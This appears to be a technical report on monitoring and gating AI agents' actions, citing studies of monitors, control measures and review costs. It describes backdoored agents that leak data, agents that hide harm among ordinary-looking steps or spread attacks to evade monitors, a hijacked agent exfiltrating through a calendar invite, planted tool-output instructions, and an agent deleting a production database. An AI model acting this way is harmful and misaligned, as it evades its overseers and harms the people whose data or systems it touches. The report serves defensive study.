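When a team replaces an agent's model, it normally keeps the instructions, tools and stored memories, and expects the agent to behave as before. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation with three models and 5,760 runs. The agents faced workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields, often under pressure from a deadline or a manager to break a rule. Each model received the same role description and, in most runs, the same memories of having resisted such pressure before.

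Some replacements changed the agent's decisions significantly and others did not. The shared role description and memories greatly improved one model's compliance but had a negligible effect on the other two. All three models said they would follow the rules, so asking them did not reveal these differences. A team has to check what its agent does to know whether an upgrade has changed it.

The timing and settings of the check also matter. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) swapped models partway through projects and found that in shopping and travel tasks, the new model's reasoning shifted toward that of the model whose history it had inherited. A check the day after an upgrade, while ongoing work still carries the old model's history, may therefore show less change than fresh sessions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deliberately altered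 models and found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, so a test could miss it if the reasoning settings differ from those in daily use.

While these studies measured agents, Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested monitors on how well they recognize agents with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the agent leak data when a trigger appears. Sanna recorded 1,198 runs by six models, half of them with a backdoor, and trained a detector on each model's runs. The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on and 49.2% of the time on the others, which is no better than chance.

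A detector can score about 50% on a balanced test by flagging nearly everything, flagging almost nothing, or guessing. The result therefore shows that the detectors failed, but not whether they mostly raised false alarms or mostly missed what they should have flagged. Part of the failure may also be due to hardware rather than the models. Delays between steps were among the features that varied most between models, and each model ran on a different company's hardware.

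When Sanna trained one detector on runs from all six models and labeled each run with the model that produced it, accuracy recovered to 90.6%. Without the labels it was still 89.8%, so most of the benefit came from having examples from every model. Sanna recommends retraining immediately after a major model update, using about 200 runs from the new model, half of them with a backdoor. A company would have to create the backdoored runs itself. Sanna's tests compared different models rather than successive versions of one, so an ordinary upgrade may reduce accuracy less.

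### Checking a change before it takes effect

A team can find some of these problems by running a monitor on records of earlier work. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into rules about tool calls and tests them on records of earlier runs before enforcing them. One rule passed every check of its logic, but 49 of 96 successful runs included the call it would have blocked. Some of those calls may have broken the policy without affecting the outcome, so a person still has to decide whether the rule or the agent was wrong.

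*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing versions of a system. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. The measure is the probability that two successive versions choose differently:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

A team estimates *D* by giving both versions the same fixed set of requests and counting the differences. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, but someone should look at the request that produced it. A second, fresh set of requests should cover whatever is new.

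For a new tool, the fresh set matters most because no old record contains the tool. Benign requests will reveal default-deny's false alarms almost immediately. To find default-allow's misses, the team has to make the agent do harm with the tracker in a test environment, for example by closing someone else's tickets, and check whether the monitor flags it.

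## Harm done through actions that look ordinary

A default-deny monitor doesn't flag an action that matches its description of benign behavior, even if the action is harmful. If a share *h* of harmful actions match the description, recall can't exceed 1 − *h*, however strictly the monitor treats everything else. Attackers can raise *h* on purpose. Wagner and Soto found in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that attackers can disguise an intrusion as behavior that an anomaly detector accepts.

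Harmful behavior can look ordinary in three ways. An agent may take a permitted action with a harmful argument, combine harmless steps into something harmful, or do something ordinary that the user did not want.

### A permitted action with a harmful argument

Permission to send email allows an email to anyone, and permission to run Python allows any script, unless the rule also restricts the arguments, as Progent's rules do. Such restrictions work for arguments with few legitimate values, such as recipients, but work badly for the body of an email or the text typed into a form. The false homicide tip was harmful only because of its text.

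Sometimes the harmful value looks exactly like a legitimate one. Suppose a customer asks a support agent which delivery address the company has on file, and the agent replies with another customer's address. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculated how well any monitor could detect such a leak from the record of a single run. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of records that clean runs produce, and *P*₁ the distribution that leaking runs produce. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean runs that the monitor passes. It can be at most

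½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if clean and leaking runs produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. At 0, the best possible score is 50%, the same as guessing. A more capable judge wouldn't help, because the record doesn't contain the answer.

Xu also tested leaks at the other extreme, where the agent gave a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type for a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared each reply with the possible values for that field scored 100%. Nine language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average rose to 83.8%. Newer models may notice such errors without a hint, but a simple rule about what a field may contain can catch leaks that a general judge overlooks.

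### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose a shop's support agent is allowed to read customer files and to email the shop's delivery company, which it does many times a day. One customer's file contains her address, her phone number and a complaint that mentions an illness. The agent takes three steps.

| Step | Why a default-deny monitor passes it |
|---|---|
| Reads the customer's file | Support work requires it |
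| Summarizes the file | The language model does this itself, so there may be no tool call to check |
| Emails the summary to the delivery company | The address is on the permitted list |

The delivery company now knows about the customer's illness. A monitor that read only the email might notice the mention of the illness but couldn't tell whether it came from a private file or from a note the customer had asked the shop to pass on, perhaps so the driver would wait longer at the door.

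The shop could take the delivery company off the list, but then the agent couldn't arrange deliveries. It could instead use a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, one that permits sending and one that forbids it, and it switches permanently to the second when the agent first reads a file. This rule would have stopped the summary, but it would also stop every other email the agent tried to send after opening any file, even a file that contained only a delivery address.

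A finer rule would raise fewer false alarms, but Schneider showed that a monitor that observes only the steps of one run cannot prevent all leaks without also forbidding some harmless runs. Whether an email reveals something about a file depends on how the email would have changed if the file had been different, and the monitor does not observe that other run.

### An ordinary action the user did not want

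*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025, during what should have been a routine migration. Its actions "appeared benign until the irreversible damage was done." Migrations often change or remove tables, so a description of benign behavior for such a task could easily cover the destructive command too.

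Records of past runs can't show whether a user wants a particular table deleted. The monitor needs information about what the user authorized, and even a judge that checks for authorization can misclassify a loosely related remark as consent, as Anthropic's judge did.

### Judging single actions or whole runs

To detect harm that lies in a combination of steps, a judge can read the whole run so far instead of a single action. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much this helps on about 6,200 synthetic runs. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In others, an instruction planted in a tool's output hijacks the agent. The language model Gemma 4 played the agent and generated most of the tools' replies. The collection also includes benign runs and copies of harmful runs in which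 the agent refuses to continue.

The researchers recorded whether and when a monitor first flagged each run. A first flag counted as well timed only if it fell inside the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one run of 72 messages, the user wants to steal employees' passwords. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag on the draft is too early.

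The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of benign runs. These results are for split tasks and planted instructions when Gemma 4 was also the monitor.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC, split tasks | AUROC, planted instructions | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks first flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; judges the action | 0.904 | 0.921 | 78% | 33% |
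| Whole run so far; judges the current action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes picked from the run so far; judges how suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.990 | 93% | 50% |
| Whole run so far; judges the overall purpose | 0.960 | 0.521 | 96% | 17% |

All four monitors separated harmful split tasks from benign ones well, and the earlier messages helped. The monitor that judged the overall purpose did little better than guessing on planted instructions, because it also reacted to the planted instructions in benign runs, where the agent ignored them.

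Timing was much worse. On split tasks, the monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the harm window on only 33% to 50% of harmful runs. Nearly all their badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. A company would probably welcome a flag on such a draft, so the 33% to 50% understates how useful these monitors are. But they also flagged runs that never became harmful. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and did so before the refusal.

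In other respects, the results make the monitors look better than they are. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same benign runs they used for testing. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The monitor that judged the current action in light of the whole run dropped to 26%, below the 33% for the monitor that read a single message. The single-message monitor also flagged 78% of harmful split tasks, so many of the agent's steps can't have looked very ordinary. The email to the delivery company would give that monitor much less evidence of harm.

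Reading whole runs also takes a lot of compute. A monitor that judges 72 equally long messages one at a time reads 72 messages. If it rereads the run so far at each step, it reads the equivalent of 2,628 (72 × 73 / 2), although real monitors can skip some steps. Reading whole runs also loses one of default-deny's advantages, that recognized actions need no further examination.

The false alarms are also a problem. If 2% of runs were harmful, and a monitor flagged 94% of those and 10% of benign runs, only about one in six flagged runs would be harmful. Pramod and colleagues also considered letting a monitor flag at most 2% of benign runs. In five of six combinations of monitor and attack type, the monitor could meet that limit only by flagging nothing.

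Pattern rules are cheaper, but they also have timing problems. Felicia and colleagues tested 847 rules on coding agents. The rules flagged 86% of harmful runs, but only 23% of those flags came at the first harmful step or within the next three, about the same as random timing. More than three-quarters of the alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

An agent that tries to hide its misconduct is harder to catch because it can choose steps that fit its cover. Pramod and colleagues cite another benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, in which a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of 40 such attacks in any of ten trials, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Showing a monitor more history may not be enough. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which agents spread an attack over several code submissions. A group of monitors that included one tracking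 suspicious links between submissions cut the share of undetected attacks from 93% to 47%.

### Following the data

Agent-Sentry traces where the values in a payment came from. A monitor can also trace where a customer's data goes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), data carries labels, and whatever the model writes inherits the labels of everything the model was given. Once the support agent has read the customer's file, its summary carries the file's label even if it paraphrases the file, and a rule can forbid sending text with that label to the delivery company.

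The drawback is false alarms, because the agent's next email also carries the label, even if it mentions only a parcel's weight. A more permissive method identifies which messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. This can remove unnecessary labels, but it takes extra computation.

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), also checks the message itself. Before the agent starts, someone labels each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it, or software infers this from existing access rights. FlowSeal tracks which records the agent encounters and compares each outgoing message with them, looking for paraphrases and coded references as well as copied text. It could therefore let the agent send the parcel's weight but block any mention of the illness. But someone has to maintain the labels. If the shop has registered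 the whole customer file as a single record, the labels don't separate the address, which the delivery company may have, from the complaint, which it may not.

A team can also trace the data after the run, which doesn't interrupt any work but can't prevent a leak. NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), does this. On 400 scenarios its designers created, it found 93.5% of the data flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. The user still has to decide whether a flow was harmful.

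Xu tested a more direct method: repeat a request after changing another customer's private data and see whether the reply changes. Language models given both replies and a rule for comparing them reached 90.0% balanced accuracy. When Xu told models to imagine the second run instead, they scored 50.4%.

However, comparing only the field the customer asked about missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Treating any difference as a leak caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because a language model often words the same answer differently. Each check also requires at least one extra run, and an agent can't safely repeat a payment or deletion outside a simulated environment.

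### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's chain of thought may reveal that it intends harm even if each of its actions looks ordinary. Trębacz and colleagues recommend monitoring the chain of thought because Auto-review isn't shown actions inside the sandbox and doesn't protect against a model that hides its intent.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but warns that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, which is the case when the actions themselves look ordinary.

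The method works best if the agent needs to write out its reasoning and can't easily control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little such control. That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The paper called these abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

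Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models before release, suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers who want to keep their models' reasoning readable may have to give up training methods that would improve those models.

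According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer of the company's internal monitoring consists of activation probes, which read a model's internal state rather than its text, and later layers include a model reviewer and an investigating agent. A company that uses another developer's model usually has no access to that internal state.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a judge, as it may have done in Anthropic's tests on overeager actions. An agent might delete a database table because it mistakenly believes the user wanted it gone. Its reasoning might include the assumption behind the mistake, for example that the table was a test copy, but the judge would need some way to check whether that was true.

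## Deciding which unrecognized actions to flag, block or log

A monitor can have different defaults for different kinds of action, so a team can work out for each kind whether reviewing the unrecognized ones is worthwhile.

### When a review pays

Let *p* be the probability that an unrecognized action is harmful, *r* the probability that a review catches the harm, *L* the loss that a catch averts, and *c* the cost of the review and the delay. On average a review averts *prL*, so it pays when

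*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

This is OpenAI's formula for the value of a flag, with the damage prevented split into *r* and *L*, and *c* accounting for false alarms. Dividing by *rL* gives *c*/(*rL*), the threshold *p* must exceed.

Suppose a review costs $2, which pays for 90 seconds of work by a person earning $80 an hour. The table compares an action that could cost the company $10,000 with one that somebody could undo for $20. These figures are invented, but the values of *r* come from Anthropic's study of paid testers and auto mode.

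| Reviewer | *r* | Threshold for *p*, $10,000 loss | Threshold for *p*, $20 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 1 in 250 | Review never pays |
| Testers overall | 0.136 | 1 in 680 | 74% |
| Auto mode | 0.89 | 1 in 4,450 | 11% |

In the invented counts at the start of this report, an unrecognized action was four times as likely to be harmful as the average action. If one action in 10,000 is harmful overall, the probability *p* that an unrecognized action is harmful is 1 in 2,500. When a harmful action would cause a $10,000 loss, each $2 review averts an average of $3.56 if the reviewer catches 89% of harm, but only 54 cents if the reviewer catches 13.6%. Default-deny is therefore worth its cost only with the first reviewer.

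A weak reviewer therefore undermines the case for default-deny, even if the monitor flags the right actions. People also catch less as prompts accumulate, so each new category of flags makes the others harder to justify.

Reversible actions are seldom worth having a person review. As the last column shows, more than one in ten would have to be harmful for a $2 review to be worthwhile, even with a good reviewer, and few teams would keep using an agent that bad.

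The cost *c* includes more than the reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the cost of a question into a fee for submitting it, a fee for the answer, and the cost of waiting. An agent that asks a question at two in the morning may lose a whole night's work waiting for a reviewer, even if the question takes only 90 seconds to answer.

The rule also treats each action separately, although later work may build on an unreviewed mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. Let *h* be the expected harm from an unreviewed action, *a* the share of actions that nobody reviews, and *β* how strongly errors spread. The cost per action is then

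(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

If *β* is zero, the best policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether *h* exceeds *c*. If errors spread, the best policy can lie in between, at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*). In an example where *h* is a third of *c*, it is best to review about a fifth of actions. Spot checks can therefore be worthwhile even when reviewing every action isn't.

### Log, review afterward or block

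A review before an action runs can avert the whole loss, but a later review can avert only the share *s* that hasn't happened yet or can still be undone. A later review is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *s* × *L* exceeds its cost, which is usually lower than the cost of reviewing beforehand because the agent doesn't have to wait.

This suggests three responses:

- **Log** the action when someone can easily undo the harm. Nobody has to read the entry until something goes wrong, and then it shows what to reverse.
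- **Review it afterward** when harm develops slowly. If the agent gives a contractor access to a customer database, the company may lose nothing until somebody uses that access, so a check the same afternoon can still avert most of the loss.
- **Block it** until someone approves when the harm is immediate and irreversible, as with a payment to a stranger or an upload of customer records.

Software can sometimes turn the third case into the second by delaying the action's effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving the user about 30 seconds to cancel a medium-risk action, which helps only if the user is watching.

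Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions more finely, into those that have no effect, can be undone exactly, can be compensated for at a known cost, are hard to recover from, or are irreversible. Their classifier treats any call it doesn't recognize as irreversible unless trusted information from the tool's supplier places it in another class.

They also tested whether undoing works. When an agent had edited a file and a colleague had then changed another paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. The usual way to undo a Git commit restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. So having an undo command isn't enough to make an action reversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly points out that reverting a local file doesn't retract a release.

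How many actions need blocking depends on the agent's job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged reversibility with limited knowledge of the customers' systems, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many actions.

Waghmare and Sufi got a very different result when they replayed 1,209 harmless runs from benchmarks that cover work such as banking and customer service. Their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, or for about 22% of calls. Simply requiring approval before every change would have led to 1,895 requests. Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't reduce approval requests much if most of the agent's changes are hard to undo.

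Irreversibility alone is also a poor reason to block, because many irreversible actions, such as sending a customer the email they asked for, are part of the agent's job. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that searches for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed action and blocks the action if it finds no good one. They tested it with six models as agents in three customer service settings, and it improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations. For the strongest agent in the airline setting, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores don't measure prevented harm, but they show that ignoring *p* can lower an agent's task performance.

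### One agent, two defaults

Suppose the team's coding agent can also rent servers with a company card. The team could sort unrecognized actions like this.

| Unrecognized action | Can someone undo it? | How fast is the harm? | Default | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a project file under version control | Yes, from the last saved version | Slow, because the team reviews the code before release | Allow | Log |
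| Gives an account new access | Only until someone misuses it | Usually slow | Deny | Review the same day |
| Pays a new supplier | Perhaps not | Immediate | Deny | Block |
| Deletes a remote branch or stored data | Not reliably | Immediate | Deny | Block |
| Sends data to an unlisted destination | No | Immediate | Deny | Block |

The agent can therefore rewrite an unfamiliar part of the project without interrupting anyone, but it can't pay an unfamiliar supplier without approval. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends the same separation for security agents. An agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but if it deletes a legitimate message, the loss may be permanent, so each kind of action needs its own level of autonomy.

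The first row needs exceptions for edits that overwrite uncommitted work, which version control can't restore, and for edits to a live server's configuration file, which may take effect at once. The team should treat both like the actions in the last three rows.

The last row covers destinations because an agent can often reach the same destination through several tools. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a test in which a defense had removed a hijacked agent's email tool. The agent instead invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the information in the invitation. The benchmark counted the attack as a failure because it checked only for an email. A default-deny rule on outside addresses would have covered both tools.

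### Running a command before approving it

The team can't sort a shell command by its consequences if the command runs code that its text doesn't show, as the approved test command did earlier. For example, `make clean && make` usually deletes old build files and rebuilds the project, but the instructions it runs are in a separate file, and in some projects they may also delete the source code.

In October 2026 Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, presented Caper, a system that runs each shell command first and then decides whether to keep the result:

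1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records the system calls, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or keys. The report also lists the files that a process read before it produced output or tried to connect.
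4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the sandbox keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Caper in effect makes a command's local effects reversible until the model has judged them.

Wu and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a development request could lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also damages a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a false alarm.

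Caper was compared with six existing systems. CARE checks commands against fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that judge the text of requests and commands. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo those changes. Claude Code's auto mode used GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge in this comparison, the same model that Caper used.

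| System | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Never blocks |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
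| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the report of effects. Without it, Caper's model still read the whole conversation, but 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9% of tasks, but Caper still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

Timing also mattered. YoloFS also observes file changes, but it leaves the agent to reverse its own mistakes. Of the 36 dangerous runs in which the agent reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm.

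YoloFS-Ext suits Caper because the harm happens immediately and shows up in the files. The 1.0% false-alarm rate reflects one false alarm among 102 safe twins. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks. The agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% with no approval. SABER has no safe twins, so it isn't clear how many of those blocks were mistakes. Wu and colleagues also revised SABER's scoring to remove false positives. Under the original scoring, harm was 9.0% with Caper and 16.0% with auto mode.

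Caper's model cost about $0.0135 per SABER task, or about a tenth of a cent per command. It typically took 3.2 seconds to decide, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. In YoloFS-Ext it blocked the harmful command in 84% of dangerous tasks. If *r* is 0.84 and *c* is only the model's fee, reviewing commands that could each cause a $10,000 loss is worth the fee even if only about one in six million is harmful. For a $20 loss the threshold is about 1 in 13,000. Delays and mistaken blocks would raise both thresholds, but model review is clearly still worthwhile for many actions that would be too expensive for a person to review. Default-deny is therefore much cheaper when unrecognized commands go to such a model instead of an engineer.

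A monitor using this method still needs rules about payments and outside destinations. Caper can restore files in its sandbox, but it can't undo an upload or a payment. It therefore cuts off the network, so its report shows an attempt to connect but not what the connection would have done. A program might also detect the sandbox or delay its harm, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried either.

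### When the estimates are guesses

The rule requires a value for *p*, but an unfamiliar kind of action has no history to estimate it from. A critic could fairly object that *p* is then a guess, and that the formula makes the result look more precise than it is.

The team only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold, however, not its exact value. For a payment to a new supplier, the threshold is about 1 in 4,450 with a good reviewer, and nobody can be confident that an untested kind of payment is safer than that. For an edit that costs $20 to undo, *p* is almost certainly below the 11% threshold. A guess at *p* matters mainly for the cases in between. It is less useful against attackers, who can choose a kind of action the team has decided not to review.

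Asking the agent to estimate its own accuracy is unlikely to help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They did better when they didn't have to supply the estimate. When given the accuracy of a simple statistical rule, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time, and 87% when the researchers also stated the cost of a mistake and let it reason for longer.

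Estimates of *L* can be wrong too. Owiredu-Ashley had three models grade the harm in 188 agent runs on a seven-level scale. The models matched the reference grade in 86% to 97% of runs, but whenever an agent's actions grew steadily worse, as when it leaked a file and then deleted it, all three graded the run two levels too low. People can also disagree. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its two authors reviewed 148 of its ratings with an AI's help. Only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved toward "irreversible".

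The choice of *L* can determine the result. Turan weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and before accounting for fatigue, the policy with the lowest loss was to send almost everything to a person.

Modest errors in *L* have a limited effect, since doubling it only halves the threshold, while the two reviewers in Anthropic's study differ by a factor of 6.5. A serious error occurs when the team wrongly believes it can undo an action, because *L* may then be $10,000 instead of $20. The team should therefore test the undo procedure for each action before moving that action to the log-only group, and treat any action without a tested procedure as irreversible.

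A third objection is that several tiers are harder to maintain than one default. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions and fine-grained ones become hard to maintain. Maintenance is a real burden, since the monitor in *POLAR* needs handwritten rules for each new set of tools, and Waghmare and Sufi's list already covers 536 tools.

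A team can avoid much of this work by sorting actions by their consequences instead of by tool. The category "sends data outside the company" covers even a tool that nobody has installed yet, as long as the monitor can detect where the data goes. Using a few broad categories will cause some extra false alarms, but the team can split any category that causes too many. Zeltser also recommends naming a person responsible for each permission and giving the permission an expiry date, so that someone has to review old rules.

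### Starting in record-only mode

The team can first let actions run and record which ones the monitor would have flagged, as administrators do when auditing an allowlist. This replaces some guesses with measurements. The team shouldn't let payments or deletions on live systems run this way. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) advises recording under the most permissive gate that is still safe.

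The alert load is easy to measure. Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions in ten working days and the monitor doesn't recognize 1,800 of them. At 90 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 4.5 hours a day. If 1,500 are edits that the team can easily undo, logging those without review leaves 30 reviews a day, which would take 45 minutes.

Estimating *p* is harder because harm is rare. If a careful reviewer examines *n* actions of one kind and finds no harm, *p* is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence, if the actions are independent and the reviewer misses nothing). For the $20 edit, 27 harmless examples are enough to show that *p* is below the 11% threshold. For the $10,000 payment, the team would need about 13,350 harmless examples, and reviewing them would cost $26,700.

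*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Under this approach, a few weeks of good behavior can justify allowing an agent's unrecognized edits by default, but not its unrecognized payments.

Even with a long record, the team can't tell whether a block would have come in time if the record shows that a session ended in harm but not when the harm occurred. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a step-by-step record of harm let them certify that at most 6.4% of sessions would end in harm under a stricter gate. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

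The record also can't show what the agent would do after a refusal, because none of its actions were refused during recording. From 7,200 recorded sessions, Zhao and colleagues could determine only that between 10% and 45% of sessions would involve harm under a gate that lets the agent try again. They then restored saved copies of the sandbox at the points where the gate would have intervened, and reran only those sessions. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% they measured with the gate running.
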